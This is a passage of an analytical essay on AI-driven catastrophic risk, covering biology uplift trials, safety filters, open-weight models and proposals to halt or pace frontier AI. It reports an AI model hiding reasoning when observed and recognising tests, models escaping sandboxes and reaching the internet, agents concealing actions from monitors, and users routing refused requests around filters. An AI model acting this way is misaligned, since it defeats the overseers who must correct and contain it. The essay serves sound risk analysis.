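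This makes the accelerator argument more plausible for some dangers than for others. Finding flaws in software is similar to mathematics, because an attacker can test an idea on a computer within seconds. Developing a new pathogen or a cheaper way to enrich uranium is much less like mathematics, because people have to make it and see whether it works. Atomically precise manufacturing is somewhere in between. AI might be able to determine by computation whether a design is possible in principle, but people would still have to learn how to build it.

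Slower discovery on average is only partly reassuring, because a black ball might come from a field where experiments are quick or where other scientists have already done the slow ones. Existing data could contain most of what such a discovery requires, much as the papers from 2016 and 2019 contained most of what Astra needed for its theorem.

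## Whether dangerous knowledge becomes capability in many hands

AI could create a Type-1 vulnerability even without new discoveries, by giving more of the people who want to devastate civilisation the ability to do it. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but researchers have begun to measure how much AI adds to people's abilities, mainly in biology.

### Motive multiplied by ability

With an apocalyptic residual of one person in a million, or 8,000 people, the expected number of capable attackers is 8,000 multiplied by the share of them who could carry out a devastating attack:

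| Share of the 8,000 who are able | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | Almost 100% |

If a single attack is enough to devastate civilisation, the world in the first row will probably be all right, but the world in the last row will be only if the police stop all 80 people.

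The risk depends on the share of people with the motive who also have the skill, which may be quite different from the share of all people who have it. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the skill, or 80,000 people worldwide. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of skilled people who also belong to the residual is 0.08. But becoming a skilled biologist takes years, during which people acquire careers they do not want to lose and colleagues who might notice something is wrong. If this makes them a tenth as likely as other people to want mass destruction, the expected number falls to 0.008.

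Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes this gap between skill and motive as one reason biological attacks are rare. It also quotes Amodei's fear that a powerful AI could close the gap by giving intelligence to malicious people of average ability. If AI made one person in 100 able to attack, whatever their training, the expected number would rise 10,000-fold, from 0.008 to 80. The number of able people would grow 1,000-fold, and the remaining tenfold increase would come from losing the protection that long training used to provide.

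Motive and skill can also go together, because people who want to cause destruction have a reason to study or to recruit others who have studied. Bostrom also expects more people to think of copying an attack once one has happened and is widely known, so an attack might create new attackers. The residual could then be much larger than 8,000.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, money and scientists to attempt mass murder. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and in 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, puts the cult's budget at $1 billion but notes that its scientists could not successfully use either anthrax or botulinum toxin.

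The cult therefore shows that skilled people can have murderous intent, but also that degrees and money may not be enough. Secrecy was one difficulty. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, lists Aum among several programmes whose history suggests that the mere threat of a police visit or an inspection can interrupt the work. People may move their equipment, or destroy documents and some of what they have made.

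A group like Aum would still have to work in secret even with AI's help. But if Aum's scientists failed partly because they did not know what they were doing wrong, a good adviser might have helped them a great deal. One failed programme is not enough to tell whether secrecy or lack of knowledge mattered more, but an experiment can at least test how much such advice helps.

### A trial with novices

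By early 2025, AI models were doing extremely well in written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a note for METR (2026) by one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial so far. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use AI, and had to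 work out for themselves which supplies they needed. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These results show no sign of uplift, but they are weak evidence because so few people succeeded. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

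The partial results look better for AI. About 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every stage the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have made these beginners somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

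Even the top of that range is a long way from the thousandfold increase that separates the first and last rows of the table above. But the estimate is for one task, and small gains on several tasks multiply. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, imagines a project with seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and concludes that helping with some of them would leave the overall chance extremely low. The conclusion depends on how many steps AI helps with, and on whether people can try again:

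| Version of the seven-step project | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| No help | 0.8% |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely on two steps | 1.5% |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely on all seven | 8% |
| No help, but three attempts at each step | 39% |

Olvera is right about help with a few steps, but modest help with every step would make success about ten times as likely. Judging by the last row, persistence could matter more than advice. But that row is calculated as if each attempt were a fresh chance, and someone who does not understand a failure may repeat it. In that case, an adviser who could explain the failure would make persistence much more useful.

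The trial tested separate tasks rather than a whole project, so participants did not have to use the product of one task in the next. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or avoid the police. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

### Whether the trial is already out of date

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners need to see what healthy cells look like or how someone handles equipment.

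A simpler explanation for some of the failures is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reached the same conclusion after reading the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

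This weakens any reassurance from the trial, because at least one of the obstacles in 2025 was a fault in the models that developers have since reduced. Some people would presumably still fail because of clumsy technique or lack of time, and only another trial with current models could show how many more would succeed today.

Results from computer-based tests are more alarming. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in April 2025. By 2026 the best models scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

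Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI scored only 28 per cent on the same test, more than the experts but about half what the models scored on their own. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, they found that AI made beginners about four times as accurate. With AI, beginners beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the fourfold gain sounds more impressive than it is, because accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent.

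The beginners' scores suggest that people often ask the wrong questions or reject correct answers. If so, uplift could increase as people learned to use the models better, even if the models themselves did not improve. The effect would be smaller in a laboratory, because trusting the model does not give anyone the manual skill the work requires.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material, though this finding covers only the instructions. Michael Imperiale, the microbiologist whose review of mirror life is cited above, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

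### Skill that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it has always been a bigger obstacle to biological weapons than a shortage of information. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one technology after another would make expertise unnecessary, and she thinks people are making the same mistake about AI.

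Her main example is Soviet anthrax. A Russian institute that had developed the weapon sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. The whole effort took five years, even though the staff were professionals with a superpower's support, and the result still differed from the original.

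Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals may do something essential without noticing it. Teams know things together that no member knows alone, so the knowledge disappears when the team splits up. Organisations have habits that help or hinder learning, and those of secret programmes tend to hinder it because they keep people apart. A chatbot's instructions supply none of this tacit knowledge, and they may contain errors that a beginner cannot recognise, as happened in the trial.

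Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people overestimate how hard it is to put dangerous knowledge to use. They cite the Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work on his own to make a bomb in 2011. They also questioned three models from 2024 and found that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that existing models could guide a motivated person in developing biological weapons.

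Both sides have chosen cases that suit them. The Norwegian was one success, and people who tried something similar and gave up are hard to count. He was also making a chemical, which, unlike a pathogen, does not have to be kept alive. The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon reliably and in quantity. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could do enormous harm without industrial production, so the difficulties at Stepnogorsk are less relevant to the kind of weapon most likely to be a black ball.

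Brent and McKelvey's conclusion goes further than their evidence. They judged the accuracy of what the models wrote, but did not ask beginners to follow it. In the laboratory trial, which used newer models, about 95 per cent of the participants who could use them failed to complete the core tasks.

Yet the trial also gives the critics some support. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells' health from a mentor. More than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak et al., 2026), written by a SecureBio team with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic skills and warns against relying on inexperience for security.

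The need for tacit knowledge probably makes attacks rarer, but it matters less if a technique becomes simpler, if a company will do the difficult part, or if a patient person has a year to practise. Ouagrham-Gormley wants analysts to ask which stages of a whole weapons project a technology would affect. Following her advice would strengthen the arguments on both sides, because a model that only helps with design would change the chances of an attack by a very different amount than one that can diagnose failed experiments.

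The barrier has already fallen a long way for misuse that needs no laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers working alone who used its Claude models to attack many victims at once, which would have required several skilled people a year earlier. In one theft affecting roughly 200 organisations, AI agents did nearly all the work. The harm was stolen data and extortion, far below Bostrom's threshold. Claude was less useful to a group in Yemen whose work involved hardware. The group used it to write guidance software for a rocket, but a test firing apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

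### Help for people who already have skills

Most of the experiments concern beginners, but AI may be more dangerous in the short run when it helps people with some training. Suppose that 80 of the 8,000 people in the residual have relevant training and a one in 100 chance each of being able to attack, and that the other 7,920 have a one in 100,000 chance each. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.8 among the trained people and about 0.08 among the beginners. If AI doubled everyone's chances, the trained people would account for about 91% of the increase.

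In the long run the beginners matter more, because there are so many of them. Even if AI made every trained person able to attack, at most 80 people could do so, whereas giving everyone that ability would raise the number to 8,000.

Developers' judgements about both groups have become less reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that public models did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to plan an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models would help, and the laboratory trial that summer found little evidence that they did.

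Anthropic was more confident at that time that the risk from experts was low. Its evaluations showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at beginners trying to recreate known weapons. By September 2026 it said it could not give the same assurance about current models, and it had restricted a wide range of biological questions on its stronger model, Claude Fable 5. Here too, the company was no longer confident that the danger was low, but it had not shown that the danger was high.

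### What Anthropic found on its own platform

The same Anthropic report gives five examples of people using Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request to help write a funding application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came through a service that sold access to Claude to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate. When Claude refused a question, the service could send it to another company's model. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

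In the second case, a scientist was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this work on stronger models, so the scientist could use only Anthropic's weakest ones, which the company judged had given mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire funding application about how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

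The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filters mostly did not intervene. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep beginners away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these scientists were neither beginners nor working on such weapons. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

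None of this is evidence that the apocalyptic residual is acquiring biological weapons. As is usual, the scientists had skills but no known wish to destroy anything. If their work was dangerous, the more likely dangers are a laboratory accident or a government weapons programme. Such a programme would belong under Type-2a. Anthropic says the cases do not show an imminent threat.

They are better evidence about how well filters work. The filters stopped much of what Anthropic designed them to stop, but people could go to a weaker model or to another company. Outsiders cannot easily check the account, because Anthropic withheld many technical details and the names of the institutions and countries. The company also concludes that its most capable biological tools should go only to users it has vetted, which is a commercial decision as well as a safety one.

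### Models without filters

Filters on a closed model matter less if people can get the same help from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A developer that withholds help from a closed model's users keeps it out of reach only until open-weight models catch up.

In some areas of biology, open-weight models have hardly trailed closed ones. Brent and McKelvey tested two closed models and an open-weight model from the same year, Llama 3.1, and all three gave accurate guidance. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports an informal comparison using a harmless question about a laboratory technique. The molecular biologist Joshua Quick gave 85 per cent to the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75 per cent to Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer.

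This was only one question, and the judge had written it himself. The open-weight models also ran at maximum effort, whereas Opus 5 ran at a lower setting. At its own high setting, Kimi K3 also scored 75 per cent. The comparison suggests that open-weight models can be about as good as a strong closed model at explaining published biology, but it does not show that they can plan original research equally well.

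When a filter blocks a biological request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. If open-weight models are as good as Opus 5, the filter protects only what Fable 5 can do beyond that level, and only until those models improve again.

Closed models may also help open ones catch up. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of secretly training models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, but it does not acquire Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But if the accusation is correct, each improvement in the best closed models shortens the time before people can get similar abilities without restrictions.

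### Known agents and new ones

An AI that helps people make known pathogens poses a different danger from one that helps them design new ones. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects the most immediate risk to come from lower barriers for inexperienced people and treats AI-assisted design as a longer-term concern.

Known biological agents are easier to defend against than new ones. Governments can list them, companies can screen orders for their DNA, and vaccines already exist for some of them. Developers can also test whether a model gives dangerous answers, because experts know the correct answers. But the knowledge is already in print, so a model could help a great many people at once just by explaining it well.

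A new agent might get past all of these defences. Anthropic's filters let through most of the work on novel toxins, and screening software at first missed many of the redesigned proteins that Wittmann and colleagues tested. But designing a new agent is much harder, because nobody can look up whether it will work. Someone has to make it and test it, probably many times. For now, that favours states and experienced scientists, who are few and mostly do not want to end civilisation.

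AI help with known biological agents mainly makes attacks easier. The attacks could be terrible, but no outbreak of a known disease in the last hundred years has killed anything close to 15 per cent of humanity. Help with new agents could make attacks more destructive, but at present it is most useful to people who already have laboratories and skills.

AI would create a Type-1 black ball in biology if both kinds of help reached the same people. This could happen in two stages. First, experts would use AI to develop something worse than any known disease. Later models would then explain the published results to everyone else, so beginners would not need to discover anything themselves. Mirror bacteria could follow this path if scientists ever built them, as could any other dangerous organism whose makers published their methods.

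## Proposals to slow, stop or jointly govern AI development

If AI might be a black ball, or might find one, an obvious remedy is to stop or slow its development. Bostrom rejected the idea of stopping technological development in general. He defines technology so broadly that this would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks that if people did manage it, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

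Bostrom is more favourable to giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. Biologists have since made a similar choice about mirror bacteria. AI is a harder case because the research that might lead to superintelligence also leads to products people want now. But training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so governments have something physical to control.

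Restraint by one country does little about a Type-2a danger, because a rival may go ahead anyway. Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to bar every state from using the technology destructively. For nuclear weapons, that could mean dismantling them all under inspections as intrusive as necessary. Alternatively, the global authority could keep some weapons itself, in case anyone secretly built more. Such an authority would be hard to create. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades, and everyone accepted that the danger was real, but they achieved only limited disarmament.

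The authority would need to settle only those disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unresolved, such as wars between great powers and races to develop black balls. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a single dominant superpower could do this by imposing terms on everyone else. A change of attitude would also help more here than with Type-1 dangers, because only a few governments would have to change. For example, the ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

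Bostrom also worries that governments may need the means of control before they know exactly what they will have to control, because they can take decades to reach an agreement and a black ball might arrive with very little warning.

### An off switch

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They would then like governments to use it for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. The moratorium might last decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without risking a catastrophe.

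According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), stopping work on more powerful models would not require switching off ChatGPT. Businesses and scientists could keep finding uses for the models they already have.

Frontier training currently requires many thousands of advanced chips. Governments could track these chips and check that nobody was using them for forbidden work. If a country cheated, the others could stop selling it chips, impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including how to make sure that chips governments know about are not being used to violate a halt, but they have not written a finished treaty.

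Counting chips would become less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given model, by about 2.5-fold a year for GPT-2. If that rate applied generally, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in five years and about ten in ten years. A halt would slow this progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments. But a halt that lasted decades would presumably need controls on research as well, and Barnett and Scher list the security of algorithmic secrets as a subject for research.

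A halt would address Type-2a dangers by ending the race, and Type-0 dangers by giving researchers time to find hidden problems. It would help with Type-1 dangers by preventing stronger open-weight models, though people would keep the models they had already downloaded. It would do less about gradual disempowerment, the main Type-2b danger, because firms could continue to replace people with existing AI.

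Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. One is a national project in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide, much like Bostrom's dominant superpower. Another is light regulation, roughly as at present, and in the last, countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate the risks as follows, where "lock-in" means that something harmful, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent:

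| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements that depend on Barnett and Scher's belief that superintelligence built soon would probably escape control. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate the national project as less dangerous. The ratings for a halt also seem to assume that it works. If one country secretly broke the treaty, it would have the most advanced AI in the world.

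### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also slow one another down without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation in which each country watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to sabotage any that might upset the balance of power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage alone might keep progress slow. Barnett and Scher discuss a similar scenario.

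Under one proposal, each government would decide for itself what AI development it could not tolerate, with no agreed limit. It would spy on its rivals and stop any project that went too far.

This punishment is much milder than nuclear retaliation, so it has to be much more certain to deter governments. If a government's rivals had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a secret project, and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it once detected, the project would have a 36 per cent chance of success. A government that expected to gain permanent military dominance might well take that chance, because failure would cost it a great deal of money but would not destroy its cities. If both figures were 95 per cent, the chance of success would fall to about 10 per cent.

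Deterrence also requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but open enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Better security at AI companies, which is desirable for other reasons, could therefore weaken the deterrent. More efficient algorithms could also weaken it, because a project that needs fewer chips would be easier to hide.

The scheme targets the Type-2a danger of one country racing to dominate the others, but it could create another if a government mistook a harmless project for a dangerous one or responded to sabotage with a military attack. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for this reason, and they are interested in how countries could move from mutual threats to an agreement with proper verification. The proposal does even less about Type-2b dangers, because no government would sabotage a rival for letting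 AI take over ordinary jobs.

### Pacing

Many people in the AI industry want something milder than a halt. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that automated AI research might soon advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The ability to slow down is close to the idea of an off switch, but they did not ask anyone to use it yet.

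Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September by saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, so that work on safety can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises his three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, including to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. The evaluators could publish what they found, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality.
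- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the growth of capabilities. Governments might have to exempt them from antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from making agreements of this kind.
- Governments would seek a global agreement, particularly with China, that guarded against secret cheating.

The evaluators matter because a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when competitors cannot see one another's progress, as Fudenberg and Koh found in their model. Amodei also suggests checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

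In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

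A calculation shows why the comparison makes sense. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes six months to develop, and each generation speeds up research so much that the next takes only two-thirds as long. If every wait adds its full length to the process, the times are:

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 182 days | 196 days | 272 days |
| Fifth generation | 36 days | 50 days | 126 days |
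| Tenth generation | 5 days | 19 days | 95 days |
| All ten together | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The 90-day rule makes the first generation take 50% longer, but the tenth takes about 20 times as long. The rule therefore slows development most when progress threatens to accelerate out of control. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company could also evade the rule by training one model continuously and claiming that it was never new, so regulators would need a good definition of a new model.

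Pacing mainly addresses the Type-2a race between companies, and it would give developers more time to notice Type-0 problems. It would also slow new discoveries, leaving more time to prepare for them. If pacing were legally required, governments could enforce the law against defectors, but only in countries that had passed it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's approach is careful enough. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good safety practices. But to have this influence, the company is racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. The blogger considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

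Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small through good choices, in which case a few extra months per generation of models could be very valuable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that present methods are nowhere near producing a safe superintelligence, slowing development would only postpone the disaster unless governments used the time to prepare a halt.

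### Company pauses

Some companies slowed AI development in 2026. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after discovering its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra recognized it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

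OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new routes to the internet, and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

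In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pause probably improved security, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be able to examine that sort of decision.

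Anthropic announced in the November essay that it was delaying the main training of its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since the middle of October.

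These pauses gave the companies a chance to find Type-0 problems in their own systems. The pauses did little about the race between developers, because no other developer had to stop.

### The White House accord and European law

In September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

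The companies and the White House agreed on deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is supposed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for these controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

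If the audits are thorough, they could reduce Type-0 accidents. But none of these commitments limits how fast companies develop AI or how capable it becomes, so they barely affect the race. In Gan's model, if the labs keep racing, extra safety work helps much less than a shared limit on research.

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information about a general-purpose AI model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce serious risks. The Commission can also restrict the model, order its withdrawal from the EU market, or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could help with Type-0 dangers and with Type-1 dangers from models on public sale. They are less useful against a laboratory outside Europe that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to build the next one.

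### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

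Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit in Shenzhen. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

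The main result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

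The warning channel and the understanding address Type-2a dangers. They might prevent a war started by a misunderstood AI incident or an automated decision to attack. But neither limits AI development, and a government has no obvious way to check whether its rival keeps humans in control.

The two countries also continued to compete. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead. These chip controls could make a future halt harder to achieve. China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to build its own supply. If it succeeds, other countries will find it harder to limit its AI development through export controls.

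### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, which is why Bostrom's 2026 calculations mostly favour a fairly short wait. If Anthropic's six-week delay postponed medicine made possible by superintelligence by six weeks, and that medicine would have prevented all of the world's roughly 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would result in about 7 million deaths.

On the same assumptions, a year's delay would result in about 62 million more deaths, or 0.8 per cent of humanity. It would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe by about one percentage point, which would make the delay only just worthwhile if all those catastrophes killed everyone. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the calculation counted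 future generations, or if it made more realistic assumptions about medicine, since even a superintelligence could not treat everyone immediately.

Delay would also hold back defences that depend on better AI, which matters more if other dangers are likely to arise soon. A selective slowdown could avoid some of this harm. Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work, and existing models can find flaws in software.

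### Rivals who do not stop

Companies already prepare for the possibility that others will be less careful. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that pauses risks losing customers, investors and researchers.

Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each generation of American AI took an extra 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The loss might be smaller if Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American models, as Anthropic claims, because slower progress in America would then slow them down too.

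This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weaker one against agreements that take effect only if rivals join. The political obstacles to such agreements are large. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But in November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay about the danger of losing control. Its author, Wang, had helped to write *Superintelligence Strategy* and was now Meta's chief AI officer.

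### The power to enforce

Any authority that can stop AI development everywhere will be very powerful. Bostrom accepts that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, people might be unable to try an alternative. Barnett and Scher rate their own plan's risk of lock-in as medium, no better than their rating for light regulation.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar objection to Amodei's proposals. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also thinks the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Both Le Pogam, who runs a smaller AI company, and the companies that want the rules have an interest in the outcome.

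The proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give a regulator. An agency that could only extend a 90-day wait would have far less power than one that could inspect every data centre and order attacks on any that did not comply, but it would also be far less able to stop a determined government. Rejecting all such authorities would not necessarily keep power dispersed, because the winner of an unrestricted race to superintelligence might, without anyone's consent, gain more power than any regulator would have.

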